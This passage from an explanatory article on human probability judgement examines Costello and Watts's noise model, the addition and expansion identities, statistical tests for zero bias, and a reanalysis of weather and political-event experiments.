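The experimenter then calculates a score for each person and pair. If someone answers 70 for cloudy, 45 for cold, 40 for "cloudy and cold" and 70 for "cloudy or cold", the score is (70 + 45) − (40 + 70), or 5 points. With 83 people and 12 pairs, Costello and Watts had 996 scores.

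Zhu, Sanborn and Chater (2020) used a later version of the design in *The Bayesian Sampler*. In their first experiment, 59 people judged only two pairs of weather events but answered each question once in each of three separately shuffled blocks.

### Measuring bias and incoherence

The mean of the signed scores shows bias, a consistent tilt in one direction. Positive and negative scores can cancel out, so if one person scores 30 and another scores −30, the mean is zero. The mean absolute score, which ignores the signs and is 30 here, shows how far individual sets of estimates are from balance. In Costello and Watts's first experiment, the mean score was less than one point but the standard deviation was 27, so a typical score was around 20 points from zero.

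A large mean absolute score can come from random error even when a judge's beliefs are in balance. Suppose a judge's answers balance on average, but each one has a random error with a standard deviation of 10 points. The variances of the four errors add up to 400, so the score has a standard deviation of 20 points and a mean absolute value of about 16. Asking each question several times helps to separate random error from stable incoherence. Averaging three answers to each question would reduce the standard deviation of this judge's score to about 11.5 points, but a stable imbalance would stay the same size.

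Showing that the true mean is zero is harder than showing that it differs from zero. Costello and Watts point out that zero lay within the 99% confidence interval of their first mean. This is weak support on its own, because collecting less data widens the interval and makes it more likely to include zero.

A Bayes factor compares how probable the data are under two hypotheses. Suppose the mean score is 1 point, with a standard error of 2 points. One hypothesis is that the true mean is zero, and the other is that it comes from a bell curve centred on zero with a standard deviation of 10 points. The data are about 4.5 times as probable under the first hypothesis. If the standard error were 10 points, the ratio would be only 1.4, which is almost no evidence either way, although neither result would differ significantly from zero in a significance test. The ratio also depends on the alternative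 hypothesis, and falls to about 1.7 if the bell curve's standard deviation is 3 points and the standard error is 2. Zhu and colleagues used Bayes factors to look for true zeros in related identities that involve conditional probabilities. In their second experiment, most of the results favoured zero and one was inconclusive.

An alternative is an equivalence test, in which the experimenter decides in advance how large a deviation would matter, say 5 points, and checks whether the data rule out anything larger. At the usual 5% level, the result passes if the 90% confidence interval lies entirely between −5 and 5. With a mean of 1 and a standard error of 2, the interval runs from about −2.3 to 4.3, so the result passes. With the same mean and a standard error of 10, it fails.

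The 996 scores come from only 83 people, so they are not independent, and the standard error in all these calculations should reflect that. Someone who overestimates "cold" by 10 points adds 10 points to all four scores that involve it. If scores from the same person had a correlation of 0.2, the 996 scores would be equivalent to about 311 independent ones, and the standard error of the mean would rise from 0.86 to about 1.5 points. Zhu and colleagues avoid this problem by calculating each identity once per person, from that person's average answers, before averaging across people. Their result still applies only to the two pairs they chose, which are a small sample of all possible events.

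People also round their answers. About 55% of the answers in Costello and Watts's data were multiples of five, compared with 21% if people used all the whole numbers equally often. Rounding to the nearest five moves an answer by at most 2.5 points, which is small compared with a standard deviation of 27. Costello and Watts also simulated judges with noisy memories who rounded to the nearest 1, 5 or 10 points, and the distribution of scores was essentially the same each time.

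Rounding in one direction could matter more. Zhu and colleagues give the example of someone who always says 70 when their answers would otherwise be spread evenly between 65 and 70. This rounding would bias the addition score only if it affected simple and compound questions differently.

### How wording moves the score

A respondent who interprets a question differently from the experimenter can reason perfectly and still get a score far from zero. For the 100 days, of which 60 were cloudy, 50 were cold and 30 were both, the answers would be:

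| Interpretation | Cloudy | Cold | Cloudy and cold | Cloudy or cold | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| As intended | 60 | 50 | 30 | 80 | 0 |
| "Or" means one but not both | 60 | 50 | 30 | 50 | 30 |
| "Cloudy" means cloudy but not cold, and "cold" means cold but not cloudy | 30 | 20 | 30 | 80 | −60 |
| Both of these narrower readings | 30 | 20 | 30 | 50 | −30 |
| "And" means the cloudy days together with the cold days | 60 | 50 | 80 | 80 | −50 |

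The score is P(A) + P(B) − P(A and B) − P(A or B). Reading "or" as exclusive adds P(A and B) to the score. Reading A as "A and not B" subtracts P(A and B), and so does reading B as "B and not A". If a respondent reads "or" as exclusive and misreads only one of the simple events in this way, the two errors cancel, and otherwise consistent estimates score exactly zero.

When the questions appear together, people may plausibly read "A" narrowly, as "A and not B". In an example that Carlson and Yates discuss, someone who has just considered whether Bill is an accountant who plays jazz may take "Bill is an accountant" to mean that he doesn't play jazz. Some experiments let people choose among "A", "A and B" and "A and not B", so that nobody had to use "A" to mean "A and not B". These experiments reduced the conjunction fallacy but didn't eliminate it.

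Respondents may also differ in how they interpret the questions. If 10% read "or" exclusively and another 5% read A as "A but not B" and B as "B but not A", the two groups would move the mean score for this pair by 3 points in opposite directions, leaving it at zero.

*Naive Probability* asked people about "A or B or both", which makes clear that "or" is inclusive. Similar wording made no detectable difference to the rankings in Carlson and Yates's study, but misreading "or" could still change people's numerical estimates.

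Near-synonyms cause another problem. One of Zhu and colleagues' pairs was icy and frosty, and a reviewer suggested that people might not treat "or" as joining two separate events. For example, someone who describes a curve as "Gaussian or bell-shaped" is giving one property two names. A respondent who reads "icy or frosty" this way may repeat the estimate for "icy", which raises the score by the probability of frost without ice.

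### Baselines for meaningless answers

Anyone who gives the same answer to every question, whether 50 or another number, scores exactly zero. Including these people makes the mean look closer to zero and the scores less spread out. In their second experiment, Costello and Watts excluded one person who gave 100 to all but 4 of the 42 questions and another who gave 0 to all but 2. Cruz and colleagues excluded anyone who gave the same response every time. Experimenters should set exclusion rules before calculating scores, because excluding people according to their scores could produce almost any mean.

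Random answers also give an average score of zero, because the two sides of the identity have the same expected total. If somebody picks each of the four estimates at random from the whole numbers 0 to 100, each estimate has a variance of 850. The score, which is the difference between the two sides, then has a variance of 3,400 and a standard deviation of about 58 points. Its mean absolute value is about 47.

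| Answers | Mean score | Standard deviation | Mean absolute score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always 50 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Random, 0 to 100 | 0 | 58 | 47 |
| Random, 25 to 75 | 0 | 29 | 24 |

Costello and Watts's standard deviation of 27 is less than half the uniform baseline's 58, but it is close to the figure for someone who picks random numbers between 25 and 75. The uniform baseline is therefore too easy to beat if people avoid extreme answers. A fairer baseline comes from shuffling each person's answers among the questions and recalculating the scores. This preserves the person's rounding and preferred range of numbers but removes any connection between question and answer. If the real scores are no closer to zero than the shuffled ones, the zero mean is not evidence that the person follows the identity.

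Exact zeros are misleading for a similar reason. Random whole numbers from 0 to 100 give a score of exactly zero about 0.7% of the time, but random multiples of ten do so about 6% of the time.

Cruz and colleagues score each judgement for coherence, then subtract the probability of being coherent by chance. If someone gives 60% to A and then picks a random number from 0 to 100 for "A or B", the chance of a coherent answer, one between 60 and 100, is 0.4. A coherent answer therefore scores 1 − 0.4 = 0.6 and an incoherent one scores 0 − 0.4 = −0.4, so random answers average zero. Cruz and colleagues acknowledge that treating random answers as uniform is a simplification.

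If someone has already given 60 for A, 50 for B and 30 for "A and B", a random whole number from 0 to 100 for "A or B" has a 21 in 101 chance of bringing the two sides of the identity within 10 points of each other. One nearly balanced set of estimates is therefore weak evidence that a person's judgements add up.

A judge who uses probability theory should do more than satisfy the identity on average. The estimates should differ between events, so someone in Ireland should give "cloudy" a much higher number than "sleety". The estimate for "A and B" should also usually be lower than the estimates for both A and B. With random answers, it is higher than at least one of them two-thirds of the time, since each of the three numbers is equally likely to be the lowest. In Costello's experiment this happened 49% of the time, which is better than random but still far from coherent.

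Another check is the expansion identity, which requires the estimates for "A and B" and "A and not B" to add up to the estimate for A. If somebody always answers 50, the sum is 50 points too high, as it is on average for random answers from 0 to 100. Asking about "A and not B" as well can therefore expose meaningless answers that the addition score would miss.

In *What makes intensional estimates of probabilities inconsistent?*, Khemlani, Lotstein and Johnson-Laird ask whether each judge's estimates produce a consistent joint distribution. This distribution gives a probability for every combination of the events happening or not, and those probabilities must sum to 1 with none negative. Estimates for A, B and "A and B" are enough to calculate it.

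Researchers can also test whether the two sides of the identity rise and fall together from one pair of events to the next. If A is the less likely event, P(A) − P(A and B) should equal P(A or B) − P(B) for each pair. A mean score of zero shows only that these two gaps have the same average size. For example, gaps of 10, 20, 30 and 40 points on one side and 40, 10, 30 and 20 on the other both average 25, but only the third pair matches.

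In *An account of subjective probability judgment for joint events*, Fisk, Marshall and colleagues (2019) compared the two gaps and found them unrelated. Random error could partly explain this, since each gap is the difference between two noisy estimates. It would less easily explain a relationship between the gaps, because they share no estimate, so an error in one answer can't affect both.

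## What a judge with noisy memory should produce

Costello and Watts propose that people estimate a probability by counting cases in memory, and that they sometimes misread a case. To estimate how often it is cloudy in Ireland, a person recalls days, counts the ones that seem to have been cloudy, and divides by the number of days recalled. They call this account "probability theory plus noise". Its predictions for the addition score, the expansion identity and the two fallacies depend mainly on one number, the chance of misreading a remembered case.

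### Where the idea came from

*A Law of Comparative Judgment*, published by the psychologist Louis Thurstone in 1927, starts from the fact that people who compare the same two things repeatedly do not always give the same answer. A teacher may prefer one handwriting sample today and the other tomorrow. Thurstone proposed that the impression each sample makes varies around a most common value. If the two samples' most common values are close relative to this variation, the teacher will often reverse their order.

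This variation makes single judgements unreliable but does not push them in one direction. Erev, Wallsten and Budescu (1994), in *Simultaneous Overconfidence and Underconfidence*, showed that random error can still look like systematic bias. Some researchers had grouped events by their true probability and found that people's estimates were too close to 50%. Others had grouped events by the estimate and found the estimates too extreme. For example, fewer than 90% of the things people were 90% sure of were true. Erev and colleagues reanalysed three studies and got both results from the same data.

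Random error can produce both patterns. When the true chance of rain is 90%, an error can raise a forecaster's estimate by at most 10 points but can lower it by much more, so the average estimate is below 90%. However, the days with a 90% forecast include some when the true chance was 70% and an error raised the estimate, so it rains on fewer than 90% of them.

In *The Effects of Averaging Subjective Probability Estimates Between and Within Judges*, Ariely, Au, Wallsten, Budescu and colleagues (2000) describe error entering both when people search their memories and when they turn the resulting confidence into a number. Their theory leaves the form of the error open, so it doesn't predict the exact size of the bias. Costello and Watts place the error in the reading of individual memories, which determines the average bias for every probability.

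### Counting and miscounting

In the simplest version of the noise model, a judge's memory holds m cases, such as days. Each case has a yes-or-no marker for every event the judge might be asked about. To estimate an event's probability, the judge reads its marker in each case and reports the fraction read as "yes". Each reading is wrong with probability d, the noise rate, which is less than one half. This rate is the same for "yes" and "no" markers and for every question.

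"Cloudy and cold" has its own marker, so the judge counts cloudy, cold days directly instead of combining estimates for "cloudy" and "cold". Costello and Watts doubt that any of their participants knew the addition identity. On their account nobody needs to know it, because the counts of each type of remembered day satisfy it automatically, as the weather record did.

Suppose that 30 of 100 remembered days have property A and that d is 0.25, the rate Costello and Watts use in their simulations. On average, the judge correctly counts 75% of the 30 days, which is 22.5, and wrongly counts 25% of the other 70, which is 17.5. The average estimate is therefore 40%, although the underlying probability is 30%. In general,

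average estimate = (1 − d)P + d(1 − P) = (1 − 2d)P + d.

The errors are random, but they do not cancel, because there are more days to count wrongly than days to miss. For an event with a probability above one half the opposite is true, and the estimate is too low on average. Subtracting one half from both sides of the formula gives

average estimate − 0.5 = (1 − 2d)(P − 0.5).

Noise therefore shrinks every probability's distance from one half by the same factor. When d is 0.25, the distance halves, so 0.3 becomes 0.4 and 0.8 becomes 0.65. When d is zero, the estimates are correct, and as d approaches one half, they all approach 0.5.

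People's estimates do show this pull. Costello and Watts (2018), in *Probability Theory Plus Noise*, cite a 1978 study by Sarah Lichtenstein and colleagues, whose participants overestimated rare causes of death and underestimated common ones. The formula is less believable at the ends of the scale. A judge with a noise rate of 0.25 would on average give 25% to impossible events and 75% to certain ones, but most people know the right answers are 0% and 100%. Costello and Watts expect conscious reasoning to correct the count, but only rarely and with effort.

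Judges have no remembered cases of Linda to count, and many questions are about events that have never happened. Costello and Watts suppose that memory can also construct cases, so a judge can imagine possible outcomes and count those. They point to evidence that remembering the past and imagining the future are similar processes. Counting imagined cases makes no difference to the addition score, because they satisfy the identity too. But it makes the pull towards one half harder to test, because an experimenter can't check what fraction of a person's imagined cases had a given property.

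### Why the noise cancels in the addition score

Putting the average estimates into the addition score gives

[(1 − 2d)P(A) + d] + [(1 − 2d)P(B) + d] − [(1 − 2d)P(A and B) + d] − [(1 − 2d)P(A or B) + d]

= (1 − 2d)[P(A) + P(B) − P(A and B) − P(A or B)]

= 0.

The score adds d twice and subtracts it twice, so these terms cancel. The remaining terms are a multiple of P(A) + P(B) − P(A and B) − P(A or B), which is zero for any probability measure. The average score is therefore zero for every pair of events and every noise rate.

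The expansion identity comes out differently, because it adds two estimates and subtracts only one:

[(1 − 2d)P(A and B) + d] + [(1 − 2d)P(A and not B) + d] − [(1 − 2d)P(A) + d] = d.

Suppose the underlying probabilities are 0.3 for A, 0.8 for B, 0.25 for "A and B" and 0.85 for "A or B". With a noise rate of 0.25, the averages are:

| Event | Underlying probability | Average estimate |
|---|---|---|
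| A | 0.30 | 0.400 |
| B | 0.80 | 0.650 |
| A and B | 0.25 | 0.375 |
| A or B | 0.85 | 0.675 |
| A and not B | 0.05 | 0.275 |
| B and not A | 0.55 | 0.525 |

The first four estimates are each wrong by between 10 and 17.5 percentage points, but they still satisfy the identity, since P(A) + P(B) = 0.40 + 0.65 and P(A and B) + P(A or B) = 0.375 + 0.675 both equal 1.05. The estimates do not satisfy the expansion identity P(A) = P(A and B) + P(A and not B), because the right side is 0.375 + 0.275 = 0.65, which is 0.25 more than the estimate of 0.40 for P(A).

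The same reasoning applies to any sum of probabilities that has to equal zero. The average is d times the number of terms added minus the number subtracted. Costello and Watts tested eight such sums:

| Sum of estimates | Terms added minus terms subtracted | Average if d = 0.25 |
|---|---|---|
| A + B − (A and B) − (A or B) | 0 | 0 |
| A + (B and not A) − B − (A and not B) | 0 | 0 |
| (A and B) + (A and not B) − A | 1 | 0.25 |
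| (A and B) + (B and not A) − B | 1 | 0.25 |
| A + (B and not A) − (A or B) | 1 | 0.25 |
| B + (A and not B) − (A or B) | 1 | 0.25 |
| (A and not B) + (B and not A) + (A and B) − (A or B) | 2 | 0.50 |
| (A and not B) + (B and not A) + 2(A and B) − A − B | 2 | 0.50 |

The eight predictions in the table overlap and reduce to three separate ones. The last sum is the two expansion identities added together, so if each of those averages 0.25, the last sum has to average 0.50, whatever process produced the answers. The sum above it also consists of two of the shorter sums. The four sums that average d differ from each other only by one or both of the sums that average zero. The three separate predictions are that each of the two balanced sums should average zero, and that the expansion identity for A should average the same positive number for every pair of events.

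The addition score would average zero even if the two kinds of error had different rates. Suppose a judge misses 20% of the cases that have a property and wrongly counts 5% of those that don't. The average estimate is then 0.75P + 0.05. The same factor and constant apply to every probability, so the score still averages zero. The expansion identity is off by 0.05, the rate of wrong counts. The average estimates for a statement and its opposite add up to 0.85 in this example, whereas they would add up to 1 if the error rates were equal.

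So a mean score of zero can't show that people miscount. Someone who calculated every probability perfectly and then cautiously moved each answer halfway to 50% would have the same averages as the judge in the example, and the Bayesian sampler also predicts averages of this form. A mean of zero is evidence against distortions that affect the four questions differently. If people used a rule of thumb that raised their estimates for "A and B" by 10 points and left the other three alone, the average score would be −10. Costello and Watts argue that rules of thumb could produce a zero only if their errors happened to offset each other.

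### How widely the scores should vary

The cautious judge gives the same answer every time, but the noisy judge's answer varies depending on which memories are misread.

Each reading of a marker is wrong with probability d, whether the right answer is "yes" or "no", so its variance is d(1 − d) in both cases. The count adds up m independent readings and has a variance of m × d(1 − d). Dividing the count by m divides the variance by m², so the variance of an estimate is

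d(1 − d)/m.

With d at 0.25 and 100 stored cases, the variance of an estimate is 0.1875/100, or 0.001875, so its standard deviation is about 4.3 points. The addition score combines four estimates with independent errors, so its variance is four times as large, 0.0075, and its standard deviation is about 8.7 points.

The underlying probability doesn't appear in the formula, so the scores should spread equally for common and rare events. Costello and Watts checked this by simulating a judge with 100 stored cases and a noise rate of 0.25. They ran each of 286 combinations of underlying probabilities 10,000 times. The scores had essentially the same distribution for every combination, single-peaked and roughly symmetric around zero.

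The standard deviation of 27 points in Costello and Watts's first experiment is about three times the 8.7 in the example. A higher noise rate cannot explain the difference, because d(1 − d) is never more than 0.25, which limits the standard deviation to 10 points with 100 stored cases. Differences between people's experiences or noise rates don't explain it either, because each person's average score is zero in the model. If d is 0.25, the number of stored cases must be as low as about 10 to give a standard deviation of 27. People may realistically call that many days to mind, but someone who counted 10 cases could answer only in multiples of ten, and many participants gave other numbers.

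People may also make errors when they turn a count into an answer, the other source of error that Ariely and colleagues describe. A judge with 100 cases would need an extra random error with a standard deviation of about 13 points on each answer to produce a spread of 27. If this error were equally likely to raise or lower an answer, the average score would still be zero.

In later versions of the model the judge doesn't read the whole of memory. Costello, Watts and Fisher, in *Surprising rationality in probability judgment* (2018), have the judge draw a random sample of N cases and count those, with the same chance of misreading. The average estimate, q = (1 − 2d)P + d, is the same as before for any sample size. The variance becomes q(1 − q)/N, which equals

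[d(1 − d) + (1 − 2d)²P(1 − P)]/N.

The second term comes from chance differences in which cases are sampled. With 100 sampled cases, the standard deviation of the addition score in the example rises from 8.7 to 9.6 points. Sampling can also make scores vary when the judge never misreads a case. Such a judge's scores would have a standard deviation of about 8 points if they drew a new sample for each question, but would always be exactly zero if they used the same sample for all four.

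### How noise produces the fallacies

The judge in the example gives A an average estimate of 0.40 and "A and B" an average of 0.375, which respects the rule that "A and B" cannot be more probable than A. But with 100 stored cases, the difference between the two estimates has a standard deviation of about 6.1 percentage points, and the average gap is only 2.5 points. The estimate for "A and B" is therefore higher than the estimate for A about 31% of the time. This is the same calculation as Thurstone's, with two probabilities in place of two handwriting samples.

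Noise contributes to the fallacy in two ways. It makes the answers vary, and it also brings the averages closer together, because the underlying gap of 5 points shrinks by the factor 1 − 2d. A fallacy occurs when

(1 − 2d)[P(A) − P(A and B)] < (error in the estimate for "A and B") − (error in the estimate for A).

Disjunction fallacies follow the same pattern. The average estimates for B and "A or B" are 0.65 and 0.675, again a gap of 2.5 points, because P(A or B) − P(B) always equals P(A) − P(A and B). The simple model therefore predicts that people will commit the two fallacies at the same rate for any pair of events.

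Fallacies should be most common when the underlying gap is small, which happens when A is unlikely, B is likely, and A usually comes with B. Tversky and Kahneman found that the connection between events affects how often people commit the fallacy. They asked participants whether it was more probable that a randomly chosen man, Mr. F., had had a heart attack, or that he had had one and was over 55, and 58% chose the second option. Only 29% chose the combined statement when the man over 55 was a different person, Mr. G. Heart attacks are more common among older men, so the underlying gap is smaller when both facts are about Mr. F.

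The 58% is a problem for the simple model, which allows a fallacy rate of at most 50% when "A and B" is compared with one particular part, such as A. The rate is highest when A never happens without B. The estimates for A and "A and B" then have the same average and the same spread, so either is equally likely to be higher, and the rate is 50%, or slightly less if the two answers sometimes tie. Otherwise, the average for "A and B" is lower and the rate is below 50%. The rate can exceed 50% if "A and B" only has to be higher than at least one of its two parts. If A and B always occurred together, all three estimates would have the same average, and this would happen about two-thirds of the time.

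Ties help explain a result that seems to contradict the noise model. Nilsson, Winman and colleagues (2009) asked people to judge the same statements twice, for example whether Sweden's population was above a certain figure. Averaging a person's two answers should remove some of the noise and so reduce fallacies, but the averages contained more fallacies than the single answers. Costello and Watts point out that participants answered in steps of ten points, which makes ties common, and that averaging breaks many of these ties, sometimes in favour of the fallacy. In their simulation of the experiment, the conjunction fallacy rate rose from 16% in single answers to 19% in averages. This explanation works only for coarse scales. If people could answer with any number, averaging enough of their answers should make the fallacy disappear, unless A never happens without B.

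### Extra noise on "and" and "or" questions

Tversky and Kahneman's Linda problem, with its fallacy rate above 80%, is further from the ceiling than the problem about Mr. F. In their paper on high fallacy rates, Costello and Watts drop the assumption that every question has the same noise rate. To decide whether a day was cloudy and cold, the judge has to make two decisions, one about the clouds and one about the temperature, and either can go wrong. They therefore give "and" and "or" questions a slightly higher noise rate, d + Δd. The average estimate for "A and B" becomes

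(1 − 2d − 2Δd)P(A and B) + d + Δd,

and the formula for "A or B" changes in the same way.

The additional noise pulls compound estimates further towards one half. If P(A and B) is below one half, the pull is upwards, and it can lift the average estimate for "A and B" above the average for A. This happens if

Δd[1 − 2P(A and B)] > (1 − 2d)[P(A) − P(A and B)].

In the example, the two averages are equal when Δd is 0.05. When Δd is 0.10, the average for "A and B" is 0.425, compared with 0.40 for A. At that value, with 100 stored cases, the fallacy rate is about 62%.

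If one event is likely and the other is unlikely, P(A and B) must be close to the probability of the unlikely event. For example, if the two probabilities are 0.9 and 0.2, P(A and B) must lie between 0.1 and 0.2. The extra noise can then push the fallacy rate above 50%. If both events are likely and P(A and B) is above one half, the extra noise pulls the estimate of P(A and B) down, and the rate stays below 50%.

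Costello and Watts compared this pattern with a 1996 experiment by John Fisk and Nick Pidgeon. The fallacy rate was 61% for pairs of one likely and one unlikely event, 37% for two likely events and 30% for two unlikely ones. A simulation with d at 0.05 and Δd at 0.015 gave 57%, 32% and 31%. The match is weaker evidence than it seems, because Costello and Watts chose the underlying P(A and B) for each of the 29 pairs to bring the simulated fallacy rate as close as possible to the real one. They say the rules of probability limited each value to a range of only about 0.15, but also that the simulation shows what the model can match, not what it predicts. The simulation did badly on one measure. When both events were likely, participants rated "A and B" as more probable than either event alone 19% of the time, compared with 3% in the simulation.

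An experiment by Jiaying Zhao, Anuj Shah and Daniel Osherson (2009) gives a more direct test, because the true probabilities were known. People looked at sets of 20 coloured shapes and estimated the probability that a random item would be, say, red, or a red square. The best fit to their averages was a d of 0.05 and a Δd of 0.04, so there was more noise on the "and" questions. But the errors on those questions do not look like a pull towards one half:

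| True probability of "A and B" | Average estimates in the two experiments | Noise model |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.19 and 0.17 | 0.17 |
| 0.4 | 0.50 and 0.51 | 0.42 |
| 0.8 | 0.80 and 0.78 | 0.75 |

Noise can't move an average from 0.4 to 0.5 unless the judge is guessing at random, and a random guesser would not give 0.8 to the most common combination. So the participants seem to have overestimated P(A and B) for some other reason as well.

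The variation in people's answers gives mixed support to the idea that "and" questions produce noisier estimates. In Costello's weather experiment, frequency estimates varied more for "and" questions, with a standard deviation of 22 points, than for simple ones, with 16. For probability estimates, the difference was only a point or two. These figures also include real differences of opinion about the weather, so they don't measure noise alone.

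Crupi and Tentori (2016), in *Noisy Probability Judgment, the Conjunction Fallacy, and Rationality*, argue that noise does not explain the conjunction fallacy. One reason to doubt the noise explanation is an experiment by Tentori, Crupi and Selena Russo (2013), which found that fallacy rates depended mostly on inductive confirmation, meaning how much one event raises the probability of the other. Pairs with strong confirmation and a small difference in probability produced more fallacies than pairs with weak confirmation and a large difference. Costello, Watts and Fisher say that the noise model can reproduce these results with reasonable values of d and Δd, and that other experiments conflict with the confirmation account. The model is harder to refute with fallacy rates because d and Δd can be chosen after seeing the results, so the addition score is a useful separate check.

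With extra noise the average addition score is no longer zero. Because P(A and B) + P(A or B) equals P(A) + P(B), the average is

(1 − 2d)[P(A) + P(B)] + 2d − (1 − 2d − 2Δd)[P(A) + P(B)] − 2d − 2Δd

= 2Δd[P(A) + P(B) − 1].

The average score is positive if the two probabilities add up to more than 1 and negative if they add up to less than 1. If Δd is 0.05, the average is 5 points for events with probabilities of 0.8 and 0.7, −7 points for 0.2 and 0.1, and 1 point for the pair in the example, 0.3 and 0.8. The sign changes because the extra pull towards one half lowers the total of the compound estimates for two likely events and raises it for two unlikely ones.

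On average, the score can be at most 2Δd from zero, which is 3 points for the Δd that fitted Fisk and Pidgeon's results and 8 points for the one that fitted the coloured shapes. An experiment with a balanced mixture of likely and unlikely pairs would have an overall mean near zero even if the extra noise were large. To detect that noise, a researcher has to check whether the score rises with P(A) + P(B) across the separate pairs.

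Extra noise also makes the two fallacies occur at different rates. The addition score equals the gap between A and "A and B" minus the gap between "A or B" and B. When both events are likely, the score is positive, so the gap for "or" is smaller and disjunction fallacies should be more common. Conjunction fallacies should be more common when both events are unlikely.

According to Costello, Watts and Fisher, the expansion identity for A is now off by d + 2Δd(1 − P(A)) on average. In the example, a Δd of 0.05 raises this from 0.25 to 0.32. The excess is still positive for every pair of events, but it should now be smaller the more likely A is.

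## What people's estimates show

The simple noise model predicts that the addition score will average zero and that the expansion identity will be off by d. Costello and Watts tested both predictions in the two weather experiments in *Surprisingly Rational*. The average addition score was within a point of zero in the first experiment and almost four points below zero in the second. The near-zero figure that Costello and Watts emphasise for the second experiment comes from averaging the addition score with a different sum.

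### The two weather experiments

In the first experiment, 83 people judged 12 pairs of events. Costello and Watts found a mean score of 0.66 points with a standard deviation of 27.1, and the scores were distributed roughly symmetrically. If scores from the same person have a correlation of 0.2, the standard error is about 1.5 points and the 90% confidence interval runs from −1.8 to 3.1, which passes an equivalence test with a margin of 5 points.

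The same answers contained a conjunction fallacy in 49% of the 996 cases and a disjunction fallacy in 51%, which also fits the simple noise model's prediction of equal rates. Costello and Watts found no significant correlation between the number of fallacies people committed and their average scores (r = −0.11). This is weak evidence because they used signed averages, so the correlation would be close to zero even if fallacy-prone people's scores were far from zero in both directions.

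For the second experiment, Costello and Watts recruited 68 students and excluded two. The remaining 66 judged nine pairs, made by combining cold, rainy and icy with windy, cloudy and sunny. They also estimated "A and not B" and "B and not A", which allowed Costello and Watts to calculate all eight sums from the previous section:

| Sum of estimates | Predicted average | Observed average (points) | Standard deviation |
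|---|---|---|---|
| A + B − (A and B) − (A or B) | 0 | −3.90 | 27.7 |
| A + (B and not A) − B − (A and not B) | 0 | 3.82 | 30.1 |
| A + (B and not A) − (A or B) | d | 25.37 | 31.5 |
| B + (A and not B) − (A or B) | d | 22.51 | 28.3 |
| (A and B) + (A and not B) − A | d | 26.50 | 28.0 |
| (A and B) + (B and not A) − B | d | 26.23 | 29.1 |
| (A and not B) + (B and not A) + (A and B) − (A or B) | 2d | 48.74 | 42.2 |
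| (A and not B) + (B and not A) + 2(A and B) − A − B | 2d | 52.72 | 50.0 |

The results broadly match the noise model's predictions. The four sums that should average d lie between 22.5 and 26.5 points, with a mean of 25.15. Of the two sums that should average 2d, one is below twice that mean (50.3) and the other is above it.

The addition score fits less well. Its average of −3.90 is 3.4 standard errors below zero if the 594 scores are independent (standard error 1.14 points, 99.9% confidence interval −7.6 to −0.2). Scores from the same person are probably correlated, which would widen the interval, but the result would stay significant at the usual 5% level unless the correlation reached about 0.25. A negative score should also go with more conjunction fallacies than disjunction fallacies, and conjunction fallacies occurred in 46% of cases, compared with 40% for disjunction fallacies.

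Costello and Watts combined the 594 addition scores with the 594 values of the other balanced sum, which averaged 3.82, and reported an overall mean of −0.01. A combined mean can be near zero even if neither sum averages zero. This one also depends on which event is labelled A, because swapping A and B reverses the sign of the other balanced sum but leaves the addition score unchanged. Nothing in the model or the questions determines whether "cold" or "windy" should be A. With the labels reversed, the other sum would have averaged −3.82 and the combined mean would have been about −3.9.

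The published averages are also inconsistent with each other. The eight sums overlap, so some averages should equal the difference between two others. For example, the addition score should equal the fourth sum in the table minus the fifth, and 22.51 − 26.50 = −3.99 is close to the reported −3.90. The other balanced sum should equal both the third minus the fourth, which is 2.86, and the sixth minus the fifth, which is −0.27. Neither matches the reported 3.82. The error is most likely in the third sum's average, 25.37, because the other three averages in that group are consistent with the last two rows and it is not. Changing it to 22.24 makes those six averages consistent, but the other balanced sum then averages −0.27 and the combined mean is about −2.

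According to Crupi and Tentori, the claim that people are surprisingly rational rests mainly on this agreement with probability theory, so it matters how close the agreement is. A sum with one uncancelled term is off by about 25 points, while the addition score is off by about 4, so roughly five-sixths of the bias disappears. This is good evidence that the bias approximately cancels. But Costello and Watts concluded from the first experiment that "no other systematic bias remains", which the second experiment doesn't support.

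Extra noise on "and" and "or" questions could explain a negative average, because it lowers the score when the events are unlikely. If Δd is 0.05, a mean of −3.9 requires the two events' probabilities to add up to about 0.6 on average. But the first experiment's average was slightly positive, even though it included thundery, frosty and sleety days, which are hardly more likely than the events in the second.

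### Later experiments and other kinds of event

Costello and Watts (2016), in *A model of conditional probability judgment*, repeated the weather test with 62 students, two of whom they excluded for giving the same answer to every question. They split the rest into blocks of 31 and 29, and each block judged five new pairs. The average addition scores were 0 points in one block and −3 in the other, while the expansion identities were off by 20 to 28 points. To check that the answers were consistent, Costello and Watts divided each block in half at random and compared the halves' average answers to the 50 questions. The correlations were 0.96 and 0.97, so the students as groups weren't guessing.

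The minus sign on the second block's −3 was later dropped. Costello and Watts (2017), in *Mathematical invariants in people's probabilistic reasoning*, give an average of 0.01 for the whole experiment on a scale from 0 to 1, which is what the two blocks produce if the second is +0.03. But the 2016 averages for the overlapping sums agree with each other and imply −0.03.

The other balanced sum did worse in the second block, averaging −8 points with a standard error of about 2.5. Extra noise makes this harder to explain, because it predicts an average of 2Δd[P(A) − P(B)], which is positive if A is more likely than B. The pairs in that block were cloudy and rainy, cold and icy, cloudy and thundery, sunny and warm, and icy and snowy. Most people would think the first event more likely in at least three of these pairs, so the average should have been above zero.

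Costello and Watts (2018), in *Invariants in probabilistic reasoning*, added judgements about political and economic events, which were still in the future when people made them. There were 198 new scores on six pairs, which works out at 33 people:

| Event A | Event B | Mean score (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Britain has left the European Union | Greece has left the European Union | −4 |
| There are more cars on Irish roads | Petrol has become significantly more expensive | −5 |
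| Climate change has a large impact on Ireland's weather | World greenhouse gas emissions have fallen | −7 |
| American forces are fighting a war in the Middle East | Terrorists have carried out another major attack in the US | −3 |
| Europe has become noticeably poorer | Unemployment in Europe is above 20% | −19 |
| Hurricanes and typhoons have become more frequent | The average world temperature has risen | −3 |

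With 33 people, each mean has a standard error of about 5 points, so only the −19 is clearly different from zero on its own. But all six are negative, and they average −7, with a standard error of about 2 if the scores are independent. The expansion identities were off by 38 and 43 points, much more than for weather and close to the 50 points for someone who always answers 50. So these people's answers depended less on the events than the weather answers did, which should have brought the addition score closer to zero, but it was further away.

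The mean scores for the weather and political pairs range from −19 to 8 points, and 12 of the 16 are negative. Costello and Watts describe the averages as close to zero for almost all pairs, which is fair if "close" means within 8 points. With samples of about 30 people, a true average of 5 points would usually go undetected, so it is hard to say more about any one pair.

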